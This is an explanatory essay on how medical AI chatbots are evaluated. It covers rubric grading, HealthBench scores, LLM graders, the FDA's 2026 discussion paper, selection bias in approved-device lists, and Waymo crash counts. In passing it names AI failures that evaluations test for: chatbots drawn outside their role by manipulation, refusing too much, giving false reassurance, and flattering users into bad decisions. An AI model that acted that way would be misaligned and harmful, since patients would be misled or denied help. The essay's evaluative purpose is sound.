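Tests on written cases suggest that severe errors may not be so rare when nobody checks the advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises NOHARM, a study in which researchers gave 31 language models 100 real cases where a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. The worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases, though the cases were hard and the study measured only potential harm. To show that a chatbot seriously harms fewer than one user in 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people who acted on its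 advice and find no serious harm from it in any of them.

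## Methods for grading answers that have no single correct version

A company that updates its chatbot every few months can't follow 30,000 users of each version before release, so it needs a faster way to grade answers. For most answers, nobody can write an answer key like the one for the stroke software. Testers instead score them against a list of criteria, compare them with doctors' answers, have a language model grade them, or measure what happens to the people who used the advice. These methods treat disagreement between experts very differently, which affects what a good result means.

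### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a free-text answer without anyone having to write an ideal reply. Doctors list what a good reply to a particular message should contain and avoid, and assign points to each item. A grader then checks the items one at a time.

A rubric for the message about chest tightness after dinner might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply do this? |
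|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms mean the person should call an ambulance | 7 | Yes |
| Asks about age and earlier heart trouble | 5 | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Says the cause is probably indigestion | −4 | Yes |

The reply earns 7 + 3 − 4 = 6 of a possible 15 points, or 40%. But if its exact words were "this could well be indigestion", a second grader might decide that this is not the same as "probably" and not apply the penalty, which raises the score to 10 points, or 67%. The two graders agree on three of the four criteria, but their scores differ by 27 percentage points. Another reply that asks the questions in plain language but never mentions an ambulance would get 8 points, or 53%. The first grader would rank it above the original reply, and the second would rank it below.

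A rubric also lets good points offset bad ones. A reply that did everything in the table, including the false reassurance, would score 73%. When the doctors set the penalty at 4 instead of 14, they made a medical judgment about whether a clear warning makes up for saying "probably indigestion".

Grading with a rubric means assuming that experts who disagree about the best reply can still agree on what it should include and how much each item matters. The first assumption is often reasonable. One careful doctor would send this person to hospital and another would ask two questions first, but both would probably accept every line of the table. The weights are harder to agree on. Here, a reply that talks about ambulances scores higher than one that asks questions, and a reply must do both to get full marks, so rubrics tend to reward long answers.

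### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI published the best-known medical rubric test, HealthBench, in 2025. According to the news site TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 realistic conversations, which cover 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a user's question for the model to answer, and the doctors wrote a separate checklist for each one. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that HealthBench groups the conversations into seven themes, scores answers on five axes, and includes a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations.

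OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 model to grade answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This is a sensible standard, but if doctors often disagree about whether a reply gave a clear warning, the model can disagree with them just as often and still meet it. The doctors' differences will also partly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but a model that always gives credit for a vague warning pushes every score in the same direction, and a single agreement figure wouldn't show this.

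Doctors working without AI scored lowest in the first round, which used models from September 2024, but doctors who edited those models' replies could improve them. By April 2025, unedited replies from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors. GPT-4.1 also graded the replies, including its own.

Average scores had doubled within a year, but the survey reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. For a person with chest pain, the worst reply the chatbot is likely to give matters more than the average one.

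In April 2026 OpenAI followed with a test for doctors' own use of chatbots. The abstract of *HealthBench Professional* lists three kinds of task: consulting about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these results:

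| Who wrote the replies | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | None | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

The score of 59 comes from examples that OpenAI chose to be difficult for its own current models, and it doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. About a third of the examples came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). This selection should lower OpenAI's scores relative to the physicians', which makes its lead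 over them more impressive.

Other choices may have helped OpenAI. It built the test and used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. The scoring also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, to stop models from winning by writing more. That is a good idea, but a 4,000-character reply loses almost six points, more than the gap between plain GPT-5.4 and the physicians, so details like this can affect the ranking.

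The table also shows that the product built around a model affects its score. The clinicians' version of ChatGPT scored 11 points higher than the same model on its own, while GPT-5.4 scored only two points higher than GPT-5. A bare model's score is therefore a poor guide to how the product a hospital would buy will perform. Newer models have come out since and may well score higher.

### Comparing the software with doctors

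Testers can also give the same cases to doctors and the software, and have other doctors judge the replies without knowing who wrote them. The testers then have to decide which doctors the software must match.

One option is to have a panel discuss each case until it reaches a consensus. This assumes that discussion can resolve disagreement, for instance because one doctor overlooked a symptom. But when two answers are both acceptable, grading against the consensus marks one of them wrong.

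The other option is to compare the software with the median clinician. This treats disagreement as a spread in quality that patients already live with. Suppose 11 doctors each answer the same 200 messages, and their counts of harmful replies are 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20. The median is nine, so software that gave eight would pass, although five of the doctors did better. The same software might fail if the testers replaced a few generalists with cardiologists. Microsoft's comparison with generalist physicians has much the same problem.

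DHInsights, a digital health site, raises the question of what counts as "good enough" when human clinicians also make mistakes and face no fixed limit on them. The median doctor's performance is a reasonable standard for someone whose alternative is an average doctor. But 11 doctors have different blind spots, each affecting only that doctor's patients, whereas a blind spot in the software would affect everyone who uses it.

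### When a model does the grading

Human grading is slow. If a doctor took 30 seconds over each of HealthBench's criteria, grading one run of one model would take about 400 hours. So testers usually have people grade a sample, have a language model grade the same sample, and measure how often the two agree. If the agreement is good enough, the language model grades the rest.

The people in such a check usually have to choose one rating for each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead testers to pick the wrong grader. They are concerned with cases where one person thinks two ratings are both reasonable, because the criterion is vague or some context is missing, rather than cases where two people disagree. For example, the same doctor could defend either applying or waiving the penalty for "This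 could well be indigestion."

An example shows how this misleads. Suppose doctors check 100 chatbot replies for false reassurance. They judge that 20 clearly contain it and 50 clearly don't. They could accept either rating for the other 30, but rate them "fine" if they have to choose.

Grader A judges every reply exactly as the doctors do, but when it has to choose, it labels the 30 unclear ones "guilty". Grader B is much worse. It misses ten of the 20 clear cases and finds nothing wrong with the unclear ones.

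| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the doctors when all must choose one rating | 70% | 90% |
| Decides correctly if the company wants to block every reply that could reasonably count as false reassurance | 100% | 60% |

A company that looked only at the first row would choose B and let through 40 of the 50 replies it wanted to block. The problem isn't visible in the forced ratings because they don't record which of the doctors' "fine" ratings were firm. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered from forced ratings unless the instructions specify what to do when two ratings are reasonable. Without such instructions, infinitely many patterns of opinion would produce the same ratings.

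They then tested commercial language models as graders on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic, fluent or consistent with the facts. They ran each model ten times per item, asking for one rating in some runs and for every rating that could apply in others. For each measure of agreement with people, they took the top-ranked grader and checked how well it would block bad outputs and estimate how common they were.

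*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that graders chosen by the standard approach performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing all the ratings people would accept. That figure is from the conference version, which covers nine models; an earlier version, with eight, gives 30%. In the earlier version's most striking case, a toxicity task, the standard approach ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best of the eight.

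This result depends on an assumption about which other ratings people would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced ratings. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing ratings, using the range they had measured in the models. When they assumed that people would have accepted few other ratings, a measure that compares the whole spread of forced ratings, not just the most common one, did nearly as well as their own method. The 31% figure is also a worst case, and none of the tasks was medical. The experiment shows that the error can be large, but not how large it is in HealthBench.

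The remedies take little work. A tester can add a "maybe" option and say exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, the tester can let people tick every rating they find reasonable. Doing this for just 100 items was enough to correct the remaining forced ratings almost as well as complete data would have. The method works for a fixed set of options, such as whether a reply meets a criterion, but not for a mark on a continuous scale.

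In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that language models used as graders often gave the same text different scores on different runs, and they described the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Testers should therefore run the grader more than once.

Legal exams have a similar problem with free-text answers, and a medical test should check its grader at least as thoroughly as *BenGER* (2026) did for legal reasoning in German law. Its grading model scored each solution on ten dimensions without information about who wrote it. On a subset of the answers, the researchers compared the model's scores with those of several people, ran the model three times and tried five other models as graders.

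### Measuring what happens to patients

Researchers can test the software in a trial without deciding which reply was right. They choose an outcome and a date for measuring it, randomly assign people to use the software or not, and compare the results. This works even when experts disagree about the advice, as long as they agree on which outcomes matter.

They don't always agree on that either, because someone still has to weigh wasted emergency visits against heart attacks treated earlier.

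The Kenyan trial shows why outcomes are worth the effort of measuring. AI Consult would have looked like a clear success on the experts' ratings alone, but the trial couldn't establish that fewer treatments failed with it.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA brought all of these methods together in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces it, states that the paper does not change policy or tell companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The main guidance documents that followed the agency's 2019 discussion paper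 on AI devices took years to arrive.

The FDA says a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, MedTech Dive reports. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet either, so the agency suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. The software would first be given a broad set of tests, then evaluated in more realistic conditions, and then monitored once in use.

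Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposal in detail. The consultancy had lobbied the agency for some of these ideas since 2024, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat.

How much evidence a company needs would depend on where its software falls on a grid. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information without pointing to any action, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting entirely by itself. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

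Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. When software acts without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive a reply is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't lower the reply's position on the grid. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors because patients can't easily check it. The agency would also look at how a conversation might develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction.

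The broad tests, which the FDA calls *device benchmarking*, have ten elements. A company would use those that fit its product:

| Group | Element | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How quickly the software escalates, and whether it reassures or alarms people wrongly |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Whether manipulation or a long chat draws it outside its role, and whether it refuses too much |
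| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
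| Clinical skill | Communication | Understandable, empathetic language that doesn't coerce or invite blind trust |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic ability | Acting safely | Planning, noticing when a tool fails, and asking a person before irreversible steps |

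This describes a safe medical chatbot much better than an exam score would. Some elements address failures that researchers have already seen. For example, Bean and colleagues found that two people who described a brain bleed in similar words got opposite advice, an inconsistency that a test with rephrased questions could catch. The FDA would also test for needless alarm as well as false reassurance, so a chatbot couldn't pass by sending everyone to the emergency room.

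A company would have to set its methods and pass marks in advance, and base its rubrics on guidelines or have experts validate them. It would have to test "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the model behind it. The graders would have to be independent of the company selling the device and the developer of the model, even if the grader is a language model. Innolitics reads this as permission to use model graders if the company also checks them against human graders. HealthBench Professional wouldn't meet the independence condition for an OpenAI product, because an OpenAI model graded the answers.

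Good benchmark results may not carry over to real use, so the FDA adds *clinical confirmation*, which can take five forms. From least to most demanding, they are:

1. running the software on records of real patients;
2. *shadow deployment*, in which it runs alongside real care but nobody treating the patient sees its output;
3. consultations with trained actors;
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases;
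5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. For answers with no single correct version, it suggests comparing the software with a consensus panel or "a median clinician in practice". It concedes that such studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how large they should be.

Only the last form could show whether people act on the advice and get better. Shadow deployment can't show this because nobody sees the output. Actors playing patients can show whether the software asks good questions, but they won't misremember when the pain started unless the script includes that mistake.

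Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative products count as devices, what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. A company making the chest-pain chatbot would know that its product ranks high on the grid, but not whether the product needs a trial.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once the device is in use. This is probably the paper's most important question. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for *drift*, a gradual change in performance as patients or the software change.

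Innolitics strongly favours trading premarket study for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one frozen version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Both points are fair, and a premarket study of a chatbot that changes every few months is soon out of date.

Monitoring is poor at catching rare errors, however. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is seriously harmful and clinicians review 500 random conversations a month, each containing one reply. They would find a harmful reply about once every 20 months. In that time, a chatbot that gives a million replies a month would give about 2,000 harmful ones. Repeating the benchmarks wouldn't help if they never covered that kind of failure. The reviewers could use software to pick out suspicious conversations, and the FDA asks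 whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, but a model would then be grading again and somebody would have to check it.

Finding a fault is useful only if someone acts on it. Many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after outside tests had shown how poorly it could perform. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it would need to decide in advance which monitoring results would justify taking a product off the market.

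The model behind a device often belongs to a different company, which may update it without asking the device maker. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and handle such updates. It also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their models' design, training data, known healthcare failures and plans for updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorize the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

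### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is right about benchmarks, since few clinics could grade thousands of conversations. It is less convincing about outcomes, because the clinic sees whether the patient comes back worse and the maker does not. Providers also have an interest in avoiding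 liability.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the most detailed objection to the competency idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, wants tests of specific tasks under the conditions in which people will use the device, with a clear account of where the software is unreliable. It opposes having the FDA certify "competency" in general.

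A medical exam samples only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but it works because human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who can explain a difficult drug interaction can almost certainly also read a dose off a label. Examiners can also rely on the doctor's years of supervised practice. Software may pass the difficult question and fail the easy one, or the exam may have been in its training data, so a pass is weaker evidence of how it would answer questions that weren't on the exam. The FDA recognises part of this problem and lists leaked test questions among the weaknesses of public benchmarks.

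But the Chamber's example tasks, such as gathering information, choosing treatments and recognising when to escalate, are almost the same as several of the FDA's ten elements. The two sides differ mainly over what a company may conclude from a pass. The Chamber's narrower conclusion is safer but harder to apply to a chatbot that will answer any medical question, because nobody can list all its tasks.

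The Chamber likes the idea of a two-axis grid but finds it hard to tell "non-directive" from "action-directing" software, and asks for clear criteria with worked examples. It worries that companies will design products to fall just inside an easier category, which seems likely because many already word their claims to avoid review. It also opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is less risky than one that changes a dose today. But with the dosing tool, the patient's inability to check the answer adds risk, and the FDA is right to count it.

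At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, before the paper appeared, a patient speaker named Cordovano asked the agency to recognise patients as users of these devices and give them a structured way to report back. Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI was used in their care, according to MedTech Dive. In an earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices generally, patients called for stronger reporting after devices are sold, while device companies opposed new requirements, Healthcare Dive reports. Patients can't report an AI failure if they don't know AI was involved, so monitoring would work better if the FDA listened to them on disclosure.

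Others doubt that current law allows the FDA to do this. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The disagreement about whether new rules are necessary predates the paper. In January 2025, the device lobby AdvaMed held that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

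### What a company could show today

The maker of the chest-pain chatbot could show quite a lot with existing methods. It could hire independent doctors to write rubrics for a few thousand messages and keep the messages private so that no model could train on them. It could check the grading model against several doctors who could mark more than one rating as reasonable. A good result would establish that this version of the chatbot usually gives the right warnings, asks sensible questions, answers consistently when people rephrase their messages, and does at least as well as typical doctors answering the same messages.

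That would be enough to reject a bad chatbot, and probably enough to justify a trial of a good one. It might also be enough for lower-risk uses, such as drafting a letter that a doctor will read before sending. It wouldn't show that people with chest pain reach hospital sooner, or that fewer than one in 10,000 of them comes to serious harm. Showing that would require following the people who use the chatbot, and the FDA hasn't yet decided whether a company would have to do so before selling the product.

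## What can be inferred from a list of approved products

Until the FDA decides what evidence it wants, advice chatbots will mostly stay off its list, whether or not they work. People still draw conclusions from the list about medical AI in general and about products that aren't on it. Some of those conclusions are sound, but many ignore how products get onto the list.

### The selection argument

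The argument for caution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The list contains only products that a company submitted and the FDA authorized.
2. Companies submit a product when they can afford the evidence the FDA will want.
3. That evidence is cheaper when experts can agree on the correct answers in advance.
4. Therefore, few products without agreed answers reach the list, and we can learn little from it about how good such products are.

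The first premise is established, because it describes how the list works. The other two are plausible, but no study covered so far has measured either.

Zapotoczny and colleagues provide the best numbers on who applies. The 952 entries they studied came from 372 applicants. Six large companies, with 21 to 68 devices each, held 24.5% of the entries, which fits the idea that money matters. But 61.3% of the applicants had only one product, so small companies can often afford to apply too. Companies that couldn't afford to apply don't appear in these figures.

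The premise that evidence is easier to gather for perception tasks has better support. Methinks tested its stroke software on 336 archived scans, while the researchers in Kenya had to follow more than 9,000 patients for two weeks. But the FDA has also cleared image-sharpening software, so testing against an answer key isn't the only route to clearance.

The conclusion holds even if both of these premises are wrong, because it depends only on advice products being rare on the list, whatever the reason. The legal exemption for some decision support also keeps products off the list, for example, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a device. The premises about cost matter more for predicting what would change the list. If they are right, cheaper ways of testing advice would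 lead to more applications.

### A constructed example

Suppose companies have built 1,000 medical AI tools. Half read scans, where there are agreed answers to check them against, and half give advice, where there aren't. Suppose also that 80% of each kind are "good", meaning that patients do better with the tool than without it.

Suppose companies submit 300 scan readers and 50 advice tools, without regard to quality. The regulator judges scan readers well, authorizing 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It judges advice tools much less reliably, authorizing 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

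| | Submitted | Good tools authorized | Bad tools authorized | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan readers | 300 | 216 | 6 | 222 |
| Advice tools | 50 | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 350 | 240 | 10 | 250 |

The list holds 250 tools, and 96% of them are good.

Now suppose only 40% of the advice tools are good, and everything else stays the same. The regulator authorizes 12 good advice tools and 12 bad ones. The list then has 246 tools, 92.7% of them good. Among the 450 advice tools that nobody submitted, the number of good ones falls from 360 to 180.

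A reader of the list wouldn't see the fall from 96% to 92.7%, because the list doesn't mark which products work. They would see 246 entries instead of 250. Knowing how many tools companies had submitted would help a little, since the regulator authorized 24 of the 50 advice tools instead of 28. But with so few submissions, chance alone would typically change the number authorized by three or four.

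The example assumes that companies don't pick their best tools to submit. If they did, the list could be even more misleading. Suppose again that only 40% of advice tools are good, but all 50 submitted are good. The regulator authorizes 30 of them, so the list holds 252 tools, 97.6% of them good. The list now looks better than it did at the start, although half as many advice tools are good.

### Reading the list as a sample

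A list of approved products can underrepresent some kinds of medical AI. In the example, advice tools make up half of all tools but only 11% of the original list, so a reader who took the list as representative would wrongly conclude that companies rarely build them.

The same mistake is easy to make with the real list. Three quarters of authorized AI devices are in radiology, but it doesn't follow that three quarters of medical AI is in radiology. Even calling other specialties underrepresented requires something to compare their shares with. Golshani and Joseph point out that earlier analyses generally reported radiology's share without comparing each specialty's share with how much clinical work it does.

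Statisticians can sometimes correct for a filtered sample. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) showed that this bias works like the bias from leaving a variable out of an ordinary regression. Heckman applied his method to women's work, where researchers can observe wages only for women who have jobs. Women who would earn little may be less likely to take a job, so the observed wages are a poor guide to what the other women could earn.

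In the simplest version, the average outcome among people who made it into the sample is:

*E*(*y* | *x*, in the sample) = *xβ* + *ρσλ*

Here *y* is the outcome, such as a wage, and *xβ* is the relationship the researcher wants to estimate, such as how wages depend on education. The second term is the bias. *λ* is larger for people who were unlikely to be in the sample, and *σ* is the spread of the outcome that *x* leaves unexplained. *ρ* is the correlation between the unmeasured things that affect the outcome and those that affect getting into the sample. If *ρ* is zero, there is no bias. Otherwise, the researcher can estimate each person's chance of being in the sample, use that to calculate *λ*, and add *λ* to the regression.

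The first step of the correction needs data on the people who were left out. A labour economist usually has this, because a survey can record the age and education of women without jobs. Nobody has a register of the medical AI products that companies never submitted, so nobody can estimate a product's chance of reaching the FDA's list. The correction also relies on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, which would be hard to defend for a few dozen advice products.

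### Reading absence as danger

Another mistake is to assume that a product is unsafe, or doesn't work, because it isn't on the list. How much absence tells us depends on how likely a good product was to get there. In the original version of the example, the chances are:

| Chance that a tool is good | Scan reader | Advice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking the list | 80% | 80% |
| If it is on the list | 97.3% | 85.7% |
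| If it is not on the list | 66.2% | 79.7% |

A hospital that can't find a scan reader on the list of approved products has some reason to doubt its quality, since more than half of good scan readers are listed. But only 6% of good advice tools are listed, so a missing advice tool is almost as likely to be good as it was before the hospital checked.

Absence from the list is only weak evidence that a product is bad while so few companies apply. This holds even if companies know their own products and hold back the bad ones, as they may well do. If 48 of the 50 advice tools submitted were good, an unlisted one would still have a 78.9% chance of being good. Absence would become informative only if most makers of good advice tools applied.

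A tool's absence from the list isn't reassuring either. If only 40% of advice tools are good, an unlisted one has a 39.5% chance of being good. Checking the list barely changes the buyer's estimate, so they have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as a trial.

### Reading one success as evidence of another

Success on one task is also not evidence about a different task. FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* explains that the agency reviews whether a device's studies were appropriate for its intended use. An authorization for stroke alerts is therefore evidence about that use, but it doesn't show that AI in general is ready for medicine or that a chatbot from the same company works.

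The same product may perform differently in another hospital. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) gives a method for deciding when the result of an experiment can be applied to a population that researchers can only observe. Researchers draw a diagram of causes and effects, mark where the two populations differ, and apply a set of rules to find out whether the result carries over and what data they need.

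If the populations differ only in age, the formula is a weighted average:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

The term do(*x*) means someone sets the treatment *x*, as in an experiment, instead of observing who gets it. The outcome is *y*, the age group is *z*, and the star marks the new population. Suppose a trial finds that alert software leads to faster treatment for 2 in 100 patients under 60 and 10 in 100 older patients. If 80% of the trial's patients were under 60, the average benefit was 3.6 in 100. A hospital where 30% of patients are under 60 could expect 7.6 in 100, if the software helps each age group there as much as it did in the trial.

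The right adjustment depends on why the populations differ. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a case in which two populations have the same mix of ages, but a measured trait, such as language skills, depends on age differently in each. Reweighting the result by language skills would introduce an error, because age is what matters and the populations don't differ in age. In another case, the populations differ in how something responds to the treatment. With alert software, that could be how often doctors act on an alert, which the new hospital would have to measure for itself.

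All of this applies when the treatment and the outcome stay the same. Going from detecting blocked arteries to giving chest-pain advice changes both, so there are no shared categories, such as age groups, to reweight. A company that has built good stroke software may be more competent than average, which is a reason to test its chatbot. Evidence is lacking even on the easier problem of how well AI devices carry over to different clinical settings, according to Sivakumar and colleagues.

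### Should a regulator approve only what it can test?

A defender of the FDA could reply that the list is supposed to look like this. Patients can't check a device for themselves, so the agency should authorize only products it knows how to test, which means leaving out untested advice tools.

This is a good defence of the FDA, and the selection argument doesn't contradict it. In the example, the regulator authorizes 40% of the bad advice tools it reviews. If it refused all advice tools, the list would contain 222 scan readers, and 97.3% of them would be good, a higher share than before. But the list would be the same whether 80% or 40% of the advice tools worked. The stricter rule may protect patients better, but it also removes the little information the list contained about advice tools.

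Refusing to authorize these tools doesn't stop people from using them, so someone still has to find out what happens to the people who do.

### Counting crashes

Another objection is that researchers can count outcomes instead of relying on agreed answers, as they did in Kenya. The best example comes from driving. Researchers can count crashes in San Francisco even though nobody could write an answer key for a drive across the city, since there are many acceptable ways to get past a double-parked van.

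In 2017 Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, told Congress that there was then no proven, practical way to establish the safety of driverless cars before they came into wide use. Americans suffered only 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles driven, so test fleets would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which could take decades or centuries (Kalra, 2017, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*).

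The driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

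The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on these streets, and nobody had to decide how each drive should have gone.

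### When counting works

The method worked for Waymo because the harm was frequent enough to count, researchers could connect it to the software, someone recorded it, and there was a fair comparison. With medical advice, at least one of these conditions is often missing.

Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, but deaths are much rarer. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far, but says it doesn't have enough miles to test deaths separately.

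The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the difference as well as the frequency of harm. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people who ask about chest pain are seriously harmed because they get care too late. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8 in 10,000. If the chatbot reduced harm by 82%, as Waymo did with injury crashes, about 14,000 in each group would be enough. A chatbot that is only slightly better or worse than the alternatives would be very hard to tell apart from them.

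Researchers can connect a crash to self-driving software without assigning blame, which is often difficult. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager who opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles per hour. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles per hour. Waymo's figures and those for human drivers both include crashes like this regardless of fault. Researchers only need to know that the car was involved, which is obvious when it is at the scene. But if a chatbot reassures someone who has a heart attack hours later, the hospital may never learn about the conversation.

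Even for cars, records are a problem. A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving their driverless vehicles, but people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its figure for human drivers to allow for this, but without the adjustment its advantage would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. IIHS found that companies had also reported many minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would have ignored. It judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a person to have told the police. It also couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

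No comparable order requires chatbot companies to report heart attacks among their users. Some harms, such as flattering a user into a bad decision, may never be recorded as harms.

The choice of comparison can change the result more than the software does. Kalra's national figure is 0.78 injuries per million miles, which would make Waymo's 0.67 look only slightly better. But the national figure covers all roads, including freeways, and counts injured people instead of vehicles in injury crashes. The human rate also varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo weights its comparison by where its cars drive. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't include it. The human rate also includes drunk and tired drivers, so being safer than average doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

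The equivalent problem for a chatbot is that people who message it about chest pain may be less ill than people who call an ambulance. Its users would then have better outcomes even if its advice were useless. Random assignment solves this problem, as it did in the Kenyan trial.

Even with perfect records, a count also applies only to the conditions in which it was made. Waymo's figures leave out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The cars' low crash rate on city streets couldn't have shown whether they would handle roadworks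 on a freeway.

The figures also combine several versions of Waymo's software. This gives the company enough miles to detect a difference, but a fault in the newest version could go unnoticed among millions of miles driven by older versions. A chatbot company that pooled a year of user data would have the same problem.

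## General-purpose models and harms that are hard to label

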